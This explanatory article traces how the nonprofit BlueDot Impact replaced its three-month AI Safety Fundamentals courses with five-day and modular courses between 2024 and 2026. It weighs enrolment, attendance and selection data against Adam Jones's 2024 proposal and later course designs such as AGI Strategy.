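# BlueDot Impact's move to short AI safety courses, 2024–2025

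## The long courses and why BlueDot wanted to change them

BlueDot Impact is a nonprofit that runs free online courses for people who want to work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It grew out of reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021. Newcomers often lacked the background to follow the papers, so the organisers built a curriculum. That summer they accepted 168 people onto seven weeks of online discussion. Jamie Bernardi, one of the founders, recalled in Johnian, a publication of St John's College, Cambridge, that the courses soon took over from his own research. He and his colleagues founded BlueDot in August 2022 with a seed grant from a philanthropic foundation. In 2023 they added courses in AI governance and biosecurity to the original one on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers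 intend. By late 2026 BlueDot had 20 staff and had trained more than 10,000 people, according to its *About us* page.

BlueDot's AI courses were called AI Safety Fundamentals and took about three months. In late 2024 and 2025 BlueDot replaced them with courses of roughly 15 to 30 hours, which people could often finish in five days. Adam Jones, who designed the alignment curriculum, had argued in September 2024 for breaking up the long courses, which were then getting their best results so far.

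### How a long course worked

The alignment and governance courses followed the same thirteen-week plan, with four weeks on an icebreaker and introductory material about AI, four on the core content of each course and five on a project. According to BlueDot Impact's *Who we are*, the organisation set the workload at about five hours a week because it expected that the people it most wanted as participants would already have demanding jobs. A new round began every three to four months.

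Everyone had to apply. Jones (2024) reports in *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that applications for one round closed on 7 February, BlueDot sent its decisions by 16 February and the course began on 3 March. Staff read more than a thousand applications. Successful applicants submitted their availability, and scheduling software sorted them into cohorts of people with similar experience who would meet every week. A cohort usually had five to eight members and a facilitator who led the discussion.

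During the first eight weeks, which BlueDot called the learning phase, participants did the readings and written exercises alone and then met online for a session of set activities. In one of the most popular activities, each person researched a different topic beforehand, explained it to a partner and then discussed it with the group. Anyone who could not make their usual time could join another cohort for the week. Participants in the March 2024 round made 1,052 requests to switch, and staff had to process 15% of them by hand.

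In the project phase, each participant had about 20 hours to produce a piece of work, such as an explainer, a policy analysis or a technical experiment. The cohort kept meeting to set weekly goals and comment on drafts, and judges scored the finished projects.

### Results in March and June 2024

BlueDot published reviews of its courses. In *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, Jones (2024) compared the June to October round with the one that had started in March.

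| | March 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who attended the last learning session | 71% | 67% |
| Participants who submitted a project | 36% | 50% |
| Submitted projects that judges rated high-quality | 42% | 56% |
| All participants who submitted a high-quality project | 15% | 28% |

The bottom row is the product of the two above it, and it nearly doubled in a single round. Jones gave the attendance figures as those for session 8, but the March course had only seven learning sessions, so its 71% must refer to session 7. Jones (2024) had earlier reported, in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, attendance of 74% at session 7 and 54% at session 8, the first of the project phase.

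The share of participants who submitted a project had been rising for more than one round. It was 17% in the 2023 alignment course and had already reached 36% when Jones wrote his proposal, before the June participants had finished. He credited the June round's improvement to changes in the project phase. BlueDot had reshuffled everyone in March, but in June participants stayed in the cohort they already knew. They also got templates for the proposal and the write-up, regular check-ins and examples of good past work. The rise in quality is harder to interpret than the rise in submissions, because June was also the first round for which BlueDot formally recruited judges, and new judges may have applied a different standard.

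The dip in attendance matters more for the redesign, because BlueDot linked it to the course's length. It had added a session on robustness, unlearning and control, partly to fill gaps in the curriculum and partly, it said when the round began, to give the alignment course eight sessions, like most of its courses. Jones thought the extra week had probably lowered attendance. But in the same retrospective he said that BlueDot might have done better than before, since people had stayed a week longer, and that nobody could know how the round would have gone without the extra week. The four-point difference is weak evidence either way, because the two rounds also differed in other ways.

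### Jones's objections to the long course

BlueDot Impact published the *Modular AI Safety courses proposal* on 16 September 2024. Jones offered it as a draft that BlueDot might never act on. He had the idea while planning a course on AI regulation, when he noticed that he was again rewriting the same introductory sessions for people who had mostly seen them before.

Jones first raised the concern that someone who applied just after a round had started could wait months for the next and lose enthusiasm. The longest wait had already fallen from about a year to about three months, and he gave no figure for how many people the delay put off. In March 2024, 93% of those who confirmed a place attended their first session, which suggests that few lost interest once they had a start date. But that figure excludes anyone who lost interest before confirming, or who saw the date and never applied.

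Jones wrote that groups that ran BlueDot's courses themselves had found that fewer people signed up for one long course than for two shorter ones. He added that he would be keener on a shorter course himself if he were unsure about applying. BlueDot had not tested whether the pattern held for its own applicants, though Jones said it could easily do so.

The application form was the only barrier for which Jones had a figure from BlueDot's own marketing. Only about half of the people who reached the form from a LinkedIn advertisement applied, though Jones conceded that some of the others would not have taken an open course either. LinkedIn advertisements had also been a poor source of applicants. Jones (2024), in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, reported that BlueDot accepted only 14% of the people who applied through them, a smaller share than from any other source.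 A third of those accepted dropped out, the highest dropout rate of any source, and none produced a project that judges rated highly. This group was small, and BlueDot reworked its advertising afterwards. About 60% of the people BlueDot accepted in that round came through a recommendation, but there is no comparable figure for how many people who came that way were discouraged by the form.

The complaint about selection had the most data behind it. BlueDot graded applications from "strong no" to "strong yes", and Jones compared the grades with what people later did. Among accepted participants, 14% of those with a "strong yes" submitted a high-quality project, compared with 12% of the rest, and 28% were highly engaged, meaning they missed at most one session, compared with 30% of the rest. Facilitators did single out more of the "strong yes" group as promising (11% compared with 5%), but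 a spot check of rejected applicants found several whom BlueDot probably should have accepted. Because the comparisons cover only people who got in, they show that the grades ranked accepted applicants poorly, but not how rejected applicants would have done.

BlueDot also couldn't simply admit more people, because the number of available facilitators usually limited the number of places. Money was another limit. In 2024, BlueDot asked donors for $200,000 to $400,000 to run one round for 400 students.

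Many people took both AI courses, and Jones estimated that almost two-thirds of the material was the same. That estimate counts the project phase as shared content, which he admitted was debatable, since a participant could do a quite different project each time. Some participants had complained about the overlap and others hesitated to apply for the second course because of it, though he did not say how many. The introduction he proposed would have replaced only the first two or three taught sessions of each course. Repetition also took up staff time. His earlier review supports this, since curriculum development took more work than any other part of the March round.

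Attendance fell during the course. In March 2024 it dropped from 74% at the last learning session to 54% a week later and 39% at the final project session. The steepest fall came between the learning and project phases, when BlueDot also reshuffled the cohorts, and several participants and facilitators blamed the reshuffle. The course still retained people very well by the standards of online education. Jones cited completion rates of 2–15% for eight-week online courses and 1–8% for twelve-week ones. Those ranges fit his view that longer courses lose more people, but BlueDot had never run the same course at two lengths. It also did not know why people left. It invited several people who had dropped out to interviews in September 2024, but none replied.

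Jones's last objection was that the long courses made it hard to defer. Because rounds were three months apart, he said, people who fell behind were reluctant to postpone and continued with poor attendance. People interrupted by an emergency halfway through would have to repeat a lot of material or give up. This is plausible, but Jones gave no figures for it.

### The modular plan

Jones proposed to cut each course in two places. The opening weeks would become a separate introduction to transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Anyone could start it at any time, without an application, a cohort or a facilitator. Its five sessions would cover how people build AI systems, what they are building and why, the risks, the benefits, and what AI safety is. Students would have to pass computer-marked tests and written exercises graded by other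 students or a language model. BlueDot later launched a course under that name, and its *AI Governance Fast-Track* went on to require applicants to have taken it or an equivalent.

After the introduction, people could apply for a core course of about four weeks, with a cohort and a facilitator as before. Projects would move into a separate course, which people could skip or take more than once. Jones knew of a couple of people already working in AI safety who had avoided the long course because they did not want to do a project. A separate projects course would also allow other formats, such as a hackathon or a week of intensive writing. He was less sure of this second split than of the first, and noted that BlueDot could make one without the other.

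The plan risked reducing the number of people who went on to do projects. BlueDot had the most to lose here, because project results were rising fast in the long course. Submissions had improved when BlueDot made the project phase closer to compulsory, although it had changed many other things at the same time. Jones suggested that an easier start might eventually bring more people to the project stage, and that those who chose it would be keener. He called both ideas "highly speculative" and said BlueDot would have to test them.

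He also worried that a course open to everyone would devalue BlueDot's certificate, which people trusted partly because the courses were selective. But he thought BlueDot could explain what each certificate stood for, and that the brand was already less exclusive than it looked, since people who had taken the course with another group, or alone, often listed BlueDot on their LinkedIn profiles. Not offering certificates for the introductory course would avoid the problem, but Jones thought this would be a mistake because some students cared about them a good deal. If people cheated on the tests, BlueDot could add an interview, a supervised exam or a small project.

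Jones spent less time on the loss of live discussion. In half of the responses to the March end-of-course survey, students named the group discussions among the most valuable parts of the course, and most of the people BlueDot interviewed that September said that learning in a group had kept them going. Jones accepted that discussion probably had some benefit, but he wanted to leave it out of the introduction because facilitators could not keep up with open enrolment. He planned to make up for this with more reading and exercises. As a compromise, he also suggested that students could take turns leading their own groups.

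### What happened when others split a course

BlueDot estimated that more than 100 local groups ran courses from its curricula, and some organisers of such groups had tried shorter formats. The student group MIT AI Alignment still ran an eight-week course under the old name, *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), in spring 2026.

The fullest account of a split comes from an organiser in Hungary who posts as gergo. He ran introductory courses, known as fellowships, on AI safety and on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He divided an eight-week fellowship into two halves of four sessions and advertised only the first. In the fourth session, participants could sign up for the second half, and anyone too busy could take it in a later round. gergo (2023) recommended the split in *You can run more than one fellowship per semester if you want*, partly because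 it let a group start new rounds more often, which was also one of Jones's aims.

His best guess was that advertising the shorter course raised applications by 10–20%, but he had no controlled comparison and said the effect would be hard to measure. He counted 82 people who finished the first half, of whom 51 (62%) finished the second. The rate ranged from 30% in a round that packed the first four sessions into a single week to 83% in one that met weekly.

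By those numbers, a split that brings in 10–20% more people still leaves fewer finishing the whole course if it lowers the completion rate by more than about 9–17%. It is unclear whether splitting does this, because the Hungarian figures include no undivided course for comparison. BlueDot's own long course was no better at keeping people from one stage to the next. In March 2024, its final project session drew only about 53% as many participants as its last learning session, although attendance is a looser measure than completion.

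A student group at Erasmus University Rotterdam reported a larger effect on sign-ups. Its four-week course drew 49 students in October 2021, and three dropped out. The year before, 32 had signed up for an eight-week course and nine had dropped out. Length may explain only part of the difference, because the group ran the shorter course itself, in person, and required it for anyone who wanted to join, while another organisation ran the earlier one online. Only one in five of the participants the organiser asked said they would have signed up for eight weeks, which is perhaps stronger evidence that length mattered.

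The Hungarian organiser acknowledged several drawbacks. Splitting the course in two meant more administration, and some facilitators forgot that the second half was optional and confused their groups. People who had taken only half the course might lower the level of discussion at later events, or apply to conferences before they were ready and become discouraged. The single-week version left participants exhausted. Most people who put off the second half never took it, even when they had seemed enthusiastic. He blamed the common habit of expecting to be less busy next term. This matters for the modular plan because Jones was counting on people to pause between courses and return.

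## The first five-day courses: transformative AI, economics, governance and writing

BlueDot took up part of Jones's plan about two months after he published it. On 22 November 2024 it announced a free online course called Intro to Transformative AI, which first ran from 2 to 6 December. The announcement, *Launching a 5-day Intro to Transformative AI course*, listed 20 places and a commitment of three hours a day for five days.

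### Intro to Transformative AI

BlueDot Impact's *Intro to Transformative AI* had five units, one for each day: how AI systems work, what AI systems people are building and why, the promise of AI, the risks of AI, and contributing to AI safety. Participants went through the readings, videos and exercises alone, then met a small group and an expert facilitator for a live discussion.

The required material in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1* takes 1 hour 50 minutes. It includes two introductions to large language models (the systems behind chatbots), a beginner's guide to how AI learns, and a paper on the "AI triad" of algorithms, data and computing power. Two more items, on neural networks and how they learn, are optional. BlueDot's other five-day courses had 90-minute discussions. If this one did too, a participant who did all the required work on the first day needed more than the advertised three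 hours.

The units closely followed the sessions in Jones's proposal, except that he had put risks before benefits. He had wanted an introduction with no application or facilitator, but BlueDot kept facilitated live discussions and required people to apply. In BlueDot Impact's *Modular AI safety courses proposal*, Jones had written that a facilitated introduction would need an application process because too many people would want to join.

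The new course shortened the wait. By March 2025 it was running almost every week, according to *Why not just send people to Bluedot (FBB#4)* by gergo (2025), the organiser in Hungary. BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment Fast-Track* lists a round in the last week of December with a deadline on Thursday the 19th, decisions on Friday and a start on Monday. The March 2024 alignment course had started 25 days after its deadline. Frequent rounds also made it easier to defer, since someone who had a bad week could try again soon. Jones had thought that running facilitated courses even once a month would take a lot of logistical work and much better systems. BlueDot was now running them almost weekly with what Dewi Erwan, one of its founders, called a "tiny 6-person team" in a comment on gergo's post.

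The introductory course was also easier to get into. gergo put its acceptance rate at about 60–70%, compared with 47% for the twelve-week governance course and 28% for the alignment course. But if BlueDot kept to 20 places a round, even weekly rounds could take only about 260 people in three months, fewer than the 400 it had wanted to fund in a single long round.

### The economics course

BlueDot next taught the economics of transformative AI, in a nine-week course from February 2025 and in a five-day Fast-Track. Both covered the same five topics: today's AI systems, projected AI progress, automation, explosive growth and distribution. Explosive growth is the idea that AI could make the economy grow many times faster than it ever has, and distribution concerns who would get the gains.

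The longer version kept the structure of the old courses. According to BlueDot Impact's *Economics of Transformative AI*, participants spent five weeks on reading and discussion and four on a project. The workload was around five hours a week, or about 45 hours in all. In each of the first five weeks, participants studied alone for two to three hours and met about five other economists for a two-hour discussion. They then chose a project, worked on it independently and met weekly for feedback. To earn a certificate, they had to attend at least four discussions and submit the project.

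For the project phase, BlueDot introduced participants to a group of people working on similar ideas. Grouping economists by topic may have given them more useful comments, but it brought back the mid-course change of groups that BlueDot had dropped from its alignment course in June 2024.

The Fast-Track had 20 places a round and no project phase. It probably took about 15 hours, like the other five-day courses. BlueDot Impact told applicants in *Economics of TAI Fast-Track* that the nine-week version had additional content, longer discussions and a four-week research and writing sprint. This project accounted for most of the difference in hours. In the automation unit, at least, the longer course added little content. Its *Unit 3* has the same three required readings as the Fast-Track's *Unit 3*, with an hour and a half allowed for them in both, and adds only two optional papers, on how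 people use AI at work and what it does to the labour market.

Both versions were for people with a background in economics from work, research or graduate study, and neither required technical knowledge. The only extra condition for BlueDot Impact's *Economics of Transformative AI Fast-Track* was that applicants like intensive study. The versions therefore differed in schedule and in whether they included a project, not in level. According to gergo, the nine-week version accepted 27% of applicants, the lowest rate of the four courses he listed.

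At this stage BlueDot was adding five-day courses to its long ones, not replacing them. Two months after its first five-day course, it launched a long economics course that ended with a project, and in March 2025 it still offered twelve-week courses in alignment and governance.

### The AI Governance Fast-Track

The AI Governance Fast-Track condensed an existing course. It covered the policies of leading AI companies and governments, then the main debates among people who work on policy. BlueDot Impact aimed it at policy professionals who needed to learn the subject quickly, technical people who wanted to move into governance, and students seriously considering a career in it. Applicants needed a basic grasp of machine learning and of how governments work, such as how a bill becomes a law.

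Participants studied alone for two hours a day and spent another hour and a half in a discussion with about five others. That comes to 17.5 hours over the week, although BlueDot advertised around 15 and said that people could fit the course around a full-time job. It directed those without 15 hours to spare to the twelve-week version. Participants had to attend all five discussions to earn a certificate, while those on the nine-week economics course could miss one.

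A newcomer could take the introduction one week and the Governance Fast-Track the next, for a little over 30 hours in total, compared with about 40 for the learning phase of the long governance course. This two-course sequence was close to the first split Jones had proposed, but its core course lasted five days instead of about four weeks.

BlueDot had first tried the same format with alignment. Dewi Erwan advertised a five-day alignment course for 9–13 December 2024, warning that it was an experiment and that BlueDot might not repeat it. BlueDot then scheduled eight more rounds in January and February, and six of the governance course. Both courses stopped after the round that began on 24 February, though people could still register their interest in future rounds.

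### The Writing Intensive

A week later BlueDot began the Writing Intensive, which turned part of the old project phase into a separate course. BlueDot had been looking for a better project format for some time. Its *Case for Support*, from June 2024, included a plan to try the project phase as a weekend hackathon that summer, and Jones had suggested a week of writing in his proposal. In October, Erwan announced on BlueDot Impact's *Blog* that BlueDot was building something to help people learn by writing.

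BlueDot Impact's *Writing Intensive* was mainly for people who had completed at least one of its AI safety courses. Participants could arrive without a topic and were expected to publish an article by the end of the week. The daily schedule was the same as in the Governance Fast-Track, but participants used the meetings to comment on one another's drafts, and an experienced writer led the group. Anyone who submitted an article by the deadline also got comments from an AI safety expert.

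This was the second split Jones had proposed, but the Writing Intensive replaced only some of what the project phase had offered. Participants had to produce an article in about 15 hours over five days, compared with about 20 hours over several weeks in the long courses. That was enough time to explain something they had just learned, but it left little time for new research or for putting a draft aside and coming back to it. BlueDot Impact later created a separate 30-hour project course for people with coding experience.

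### How long the courses lasted

BlueDot no longer listed any of these courses in early 2026. The table gives the dates BlueDot advertised for each course or, where it advertised none, the evidence for when the course was open.

| Course | Length | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Intro to Transformative AI | 5 days | From 2 December 2024; still open to applications in April 2025 |
| AI Alignment Fast-Track | 5 days | 9–13 December 2024, then eight rounds from 6 January to 28 February 2025 |
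| AI Governance Fast-Track | 5 days | Six rounds from 13 January to 28 February 2025 |
| Economics of Transformative AI | 9 weeks | From February 2025 |
| Economics Fast-Track | 5 days | On offer alongside the nine-week version |
| Writing Intensive | 5 days | Four rounds from 3 to 28 March 2025 |

BlueDot does not seem to have announced the end of the introduction or the economics course. BlueDot Impact's *Course portfolio vision*, published later in 2025, set out a new set of courses that included neither. It made a two-hour course, The Future of AI, the starting point for beginners, and it named economists among the people the field needed but included no foundational course for them. *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)* (Landes, 2026) listed the four courses that BlueDot was running on 14 February 2026, and neither was among them. The introduction therefore ended between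 April 2025 and February 2026, and the economics course in the year before February 2026. The old web pages do not reliably show when the courses ended, because in May 2026 the page for the introduction still had an invitation to apply for one of 20 places.

### Evidence on the five-day format

BlueDot had published reviews of its long courses, but it does not appear to have published one for any of the five-day courses or said how many people completed them. Completion figures would help show whether shorter courses lose fewer people, as Jones had expected, and BlueDot should have plenty of data after a few months of weekly rounds.

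Participants' own accounts are missing too. BlueDot Impact told applicants to the Governance Fast-Track that participants really valued the group discussions, but it advertised the nine-week economics course with almost the same sentence, so the claim is weak evidence about the five-day format. It also reported that its product manager, who had already written a book, found the Writing Intensive valuable.

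The closest thing to a comparison comes from the leader of AI Safety Hungary, who compared the weekly and single-week versions of the first half of his effective altruism fellowship. He ran the single-week version in the summer and in the week before term.

| | Four sessions in one week | Four weekly sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | $565 | $471 |
| Applicants | 25 | 18 |
| Standout attendees | 8 | 6 |
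| Spending per applicant | $22.61 | $26.19 |
| Spending per standout attendee | $70.66 | $78.57 |

The organiser gave these figures in a discussion of marketing, and they measure the cost per applicant, not per participant. The intensive version looks slightly cheaper, but with one fewer standout attendee it would have cost about $81 for each and been the more expensive of the two. In both versions, about a third of applicants became standout attendees. He said he was only "eyeballing" the results and had not tested whether they were statistically significant. Even if they were, he would give them little weight because too many other things had differed between the programmes.

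He had no completion rates to compare, because he had not pressed facilitators hard enough to record attendance. Attendance seemed to him somewhat better in the intensive version but more "hit or miss". Someone with an unexpected commitment might miss one session of a weekly course, but would be more likely to abandon an intensive one. People who missed a day also had no time to catch up on the reading. The week tired participants and kept the coordinator busy. He recommended taking Wednesday off or having people do the reading during the sessions. He also wondered whether people need more time to absorb unfamiliar ideas, but he still thought the format was worth more experiments.

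We can learn almost nothing about BlueDot from the cost figures, because it recruited internationally for online courses on a different subject. The strain is probably more comparable, since BlueDot's participants met on five consecutive days and had about two hours of preparation for each meeting. The format may even have suited these participants less well. The organiser recommended it for university students, because their free time varies more than that of professionals, and advised against holding it while they had classes. BlueDot was most interested in experienced professionals and expected many of them to take the course while working full time.

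Facilitators face a similar problem. The organiser found that people with jobs could spare two hours a week for a month much more easily than eight hours in one week. A BlueDot facilitator had to lead seven and a half hours of discussion between Monday and Friday. BlueDot pays its facilitators, which may have helped, but a shortage of willing facilitators had already limited the size of its long courses.

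## The 2025 set of courses: The Future of AI, AGI Strategy and the specialist tracks

BlueDot's first five-day courses changed the format of its teaching more than the subject matter, but in 2025 it reconsidered the subject matter too. In a blog post, *Our vision for comprehensive AI safety training*, it announced a new set of courses that it would launch in late 2025 and extend over the following year. The post dates from 2025, because BlueDot wrote in it that OpenAI had announced its o3 model "last December". It appeared no later than 15 September, the date of the podcast notes for Into AI Safety's *Growing BlueDot's Impact w/ Li-Lian Ang* (2025), which link to it. BlueDot probably published it that summer, since the post describes AGI Strategy as an upcoming course and BlueDot was taking applications for that course by early September.

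### Why BlueDot wanted new courses

BlueDot gave two reasons. o3 was an early reasoning model, a type that works through a problem at length before answering, and its results in coding, mathematics and general reasoning surprised even experts. BlueDot's staff reviewed their courses and decided that they were not comprehensive enough for what was coming. They then interviewed more than 50 people in AI safety about how soon AI might pose major risks, what it would cost to keep such systems under control, how quickly bad actors would get the most advanced capabilities, whether AI would make it easier to attack society or to defend it, and how much evidence governments would need before they acted.

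Both reasons concern what BlueDot should teach, whereas Jones's objections in 2024 were mostly about length, enrolment and repetition. BlueDot raised none of those objections in the new plan, and gave a length only for The Future of AI. The o3 model cannot explain the move to short courses, because BlueDot's first five-day course had finished two weeks before OpenAI announced it. The 2024 objections remain the best explanation for the format, although Jones had left for the AI company Anthropic by the time the plan came out.

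### Five layers and three levels

BlueDot heard about conflicting strategies. People who worried most about bad actors leaned towards central government control of AI training and deployment, while those who worried most about concentrated power leaned towards decentralised training and a more resilient society. BlueDot adopted defence in depth rather than choosing between them. Under this principle, several independent layers of protection are safer than one, because if one fails, another can still work. Nuclear reactors, for example, have both backup cooling and containment vessels. BlueDot sorted most work on AI safety into five layers.

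| Layer | Aim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Stop rogue, hostile or unsafe actors from building unacceptably dangerous AI | International treaties |
| Detect | Find out what AI systems can do before they cause harm | Tests of dangerous capabilities |
| Constrain | Keep AI systems under control even if they have dangerous capabilities | Defences against jailbreaks |
| Withstand | Make society resilient to threats that AI enables | Stronger cybersecurity |
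| Adapt | Manage social change and spread prosperity | Economic policy reform |

BlueDot expected fierce disagreement about what counts as "dangerous", but thought people should argue about how thick each layer should be, not whether to have it. The layered model depends on the layers failing independently, which is harder to arrange for AI than for a reactor. If a test missed a dangerous capability, the government would have less reason to stop the developer, and the developer less reason to restrict the AI system, so one mistake could weaken three layers. For planning courses, though, BlueDot only needed the layered model to identify what kinds of people the field lacked. It used the model to argue for training treaty negotiators, chip security experts and crisis responders as well as AI safety researchers.

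The plan had three levels, with The Future of AI as the starter course. The second level had four parallel foundational courses: AGI Strategy for leaders and entrepreneurs, AI Governance for policymakers, Technical AI Safety for machine-learning engineers, and Defensive Engineering for people who build resilient infrastructure and response systems. The advanced level would be intensive programmes on particular problems. BlueDot left their content open until it had hired specialists, who would each look for gaps in one area, recruit and train people to fill them, and help those people find jobs.

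### The Future of AI

BlueDot had opened The Future of AI by the start of June 2025, when it was advertising the *Future of AI Community Launch*, an online event for people who had completed the course or been accepted onto another BlueDot course. A listing on the effective altruism movement's website, *The Future of AI Course*, described a two-hour course covering how current AI systems work, why very powerful AI could arrive within the decade, how that would affect work and daily life, and what people could do about it. Students try AI tools in their browser and answer reflection prompts. The course was still two hours long in June 2026, but by November BlueDot Impact's *The Future of AI* was down to 90 minutes.

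It is as open as the introduction Jones proposed in 2024, since anyone can begin at once without an application, a cohort or a facilitator. But Jones's introduction would have replaced about 10 to 15 hours of each long course. This two-hour course for the general public could not do that, and BlueDot does not require it for any of the foundational courses.

Jones also wanted tests. BlueDot awards a certificate for The Future of AI and calls it "industry-recognized", but mentions no test that students must pass to get it.

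### How AGI Strategy works

BlueDot took applications for AGI Strategy until 19 September 2025. A pilot cohort ran for six weeks that autumn, but it is unclear whether its participants applied in that round or an earlier one.

People can take BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* course intensively, at five hours a day for five days, or part-time, at five hours a week for five weeks. Both formats have the same content. Each day or week, participants spend three hours reading and writing, then join about eight others for a two-hour Zoom discussion led by someone who works on AI safety.

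AGI Strategy therefore takes 25 hours, about 38% of the 65 hours that a thirteen-week course would take at five hours a week. In *Blue Dot AI Alignment Course* (2024), a participant described the long course as eight weeks of content and four of project work, which would take 60 hours and raise the share to 42%. Either way, 15 of the hours saved came from the taught part of the course and the rest from dropping the project phase.

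AGI Strategy is also longer than the Fast-Tracks, which took about 15 hours. BlueDot recommends the intensive format only to people who can clear a week, and the part-time format to those with other commitments. The part-time format addresses the main weakness of the Fast-Tracks, which had no five-week option. Facilitators can also choose between the formats, which matters because an intensive cohort now needs ten hours of live discussion in a week instead of seven and a half. BlueDot does not appear to have published completion rates for the two formats. Comparing them would be a good test of whether intensity or length causes people to drop out.

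BlueDot Impact planned AGI Strategy as one of four parallel courses, but by November 2026 it was telling visitors to its homepage that most people start with AGI Strategy and then specialise. The course had become the shared introduction that Jones wanted, but without the open entry. In April 2026, Li-Lian Ang of BlueDot wrote in *Is the AGI strategy course right for you?* that the course rejected more than half of applications. The 2024 introduction to transformative AI had accepted about 60–70%.

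Ang said BlueDot did not select participants on their CVs alone. It had turned down people from prestigious institutions who wrote three-word applications, and it looked for people who were already applying for jobs, building things or writing. It also used the application to judge how someone would behave in a group discussion. BlueDot has not said whether these criteria are better than its 2024 grades at predicting what participants go on to do.

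### What AGI Strategy teaches

BlueDot revised the course substantially between April and September 2026. The units before and after the revision were:

| Unit | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Racing to a Better Future | The Race to AGI |
| 2 | Drivers of AI Progress | Drivers of AI Progress |
| 3 | Pathways to Harm | Pathways to Harm |
| 4 | Defence in Depth | Strategies for the AGI Transition |
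| 5 | Start Contributing | Start Contributing |

In the March version of BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, participants began by imagining a good future and looking at how to steer the race to build AGI. The second unit covered technical trends and a possible intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development. In the third, they surveyed possible harms and decided which mattered most. They could then choose among power concentration, gradual disempowerment (people slowly losing influence as AI takes over more of what they do), catastrophic pandemics and the collapse of critical infrastructure. After a unit on defences, they chose an area to work in, studied it for an hour and wrote a personal action plan.

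The lesson times BlueDot listed add up to between 12 hours 20 minutes and 13 hours of reading and exercises for participants who chose one of the four harms, and 16 hours for those who studied all four. These totals exclude two hours of optional advice in the last unit. BlueDot now advertises the course as taking 15 hours. The course therefore fitted its schedule only if participants skipped most of the detailed material on harms, and they could finish it without doing the lesson on pandemics, for example.

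The September version of BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* has lessons on loss of control, authoritarianism and biological misuse. These are no longer labelled as options, and a further lesson brings the arguments together, so participants probably study all three. No lesson in the March version had loss of control as its title, although it is a central concern of the alignment field, where BlueDot began.

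BlueDot has gradually moved away from teaching defence in depth. By March 2026 the unit of that name had lessons on only three of the original five layers: prevent, constrain and withstand. By September BlueDot had replaced it with a unit that covers the technical challenge, the pace of AI development and alternative strategies, and ends with objections and participants' own assessment of the situation. The new unit seems better suited to a field whose experts disagree about strategy, because participants have to weigh competing plans instead of learning one framework. But BlueDot does not appear to have explained the change, and it has not published any results showing whether people learn more from the new version.

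### Monthly starts and a single website

BlueDot Impact says it launched monthly courses in 2025. In March 2026 its homepage, as copied in Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact*, advertised AGI Strategy as starting every month. The long courses had started every three to four months, so the longest wait for a new round fell by at least two-thirds. Monthly rounds were less frequent than the almost weekly rounds of the 2024 introductory course, but BlueDot was now running several courses at once. In November 2026 the deadlines were the 15th for governance and biosecurity, the 22nd for technical safety and the 29th for AGI Strategy.

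BlueDot also merged its course websites and stopped using the name AI Safety Fundamentals for its courses. Many students were taking courses in both AI safety and biosecurity, and staff had to copy every technical change from one site to another. Past participants kept their materials and certificates. BlueDot announced the merger after The Future of AI had opened. The announcement probably came before the new plan, because BlueDot reported having trained 3,500 people in the announcement and about 5,000 in the plan. In March 2026, the old governance course's address led to the new Frontier AI Governance course, as a copy of the page in Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Fundamentals Governance Track* shows.

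### What became of the specialist tracks

BlueDot launched three of the four foundational courses it had planned. The fourth, Defensive Engineering, was not on BlueDot's homepage in November, nor was it among the four courses Landes listed in February 2026, which were AGI Strategy, Technical AI Safety, Frontier AI Governance and Biosecurity. BlueDot does not appear to have announced dropping the course.

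The biosecurity course covers some of the same topics. BlueDot Impact describes it as a 30-hour course on preventing, detecting and responding to pandemics, including attacks that use AI. Its intended audience includes engineers. BlueDot had also wanted to train cybersecurity specialists and crisis responders, but it has no separate course for either.

BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* course takes 30 hours, over six days or six weeks. Participants study how to train safer models, examine their internal workings, test them and keep them under control. BlueDot strongly recommends taking AGI Strategy first but does not require it.

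BlueDot Impact's governance course took 25 hours in July 2026, and BlueDot recommended AGI Strategy as preparation. By November the course, *Frontier AI Governance*, took about 40 hours over six units, and applicants did not need to have taken another BlueDot course. It may have grown partly because BlueDot could no longer assume that participants knew the background. The intensive version now takes six or seven hours a day for six days.

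Projects became a separate course, as Jones had suggested. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* is mainly for graduates of the technical course, who get priority, but others can apply if they know the subject well enough. Participants spend 25 hours on a project, down from the 30 BlueDot listed in July 2026, and meet an expert and about eight other participants for an hour each week. One five-week round ran from 18 May to 21 June 2026, according to Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *BlueDot Technical AI Safety Project Sprint May 2026*.

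The sprint is more ambitious than the 2025 Writing Intensive. Participants have reproduced findings by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and fixed problems in TransformerLens, a software tool for studying how language models work. They must publish a write-up, and they can apply for a grant for computing power. People who cannot code may write an essay instead. BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026) lists a post titled "Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project", which suggests that BlueDot encourages participants to let AI write much of their code. This may let them do in 25 hours what would have taken much longer in 2024.

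The advanced level has so far consisted more of short programmes than of courses. One is Incubator Week, in which participants spend five days in London developing an idea for a new organisation and then ask BlueDot for funding. *Announcing Incubator Week v2* describes AGI Strategy and Technical AI Safety as "feeders" for the programme.

Each course is shorter than the old ones, but someone who takes several may spend as long studying as before. AGI Strategy followed by the governance course takes about 65 hours, the same as a thirteen-week course, and includes no project phase. AGI Strategy, Technical AI Safety and the project sprint together take 80 hours. People can now stop after 25 hours with a certificate, or leave months between courses. They also have to apply again each time.

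### Praise and criticism

Few participants have published detailed accounts of AGI Strategy. One of the fullest came from a microbiologist in Nigeria, who liked that the course treated AGI as a problem of incentives, coordination and institutions as well as technology. He also valued the pressure to turn ideas into a project. He arrived with a vague interest in using genetic sequencing to prepare for pandemics and left with a plan for a mobile laboratory to take samples in rural areas. BlueDot wants the final unit to produce this kind of result, but he said that nobody in biosecurity had yet shown interest in the idea.

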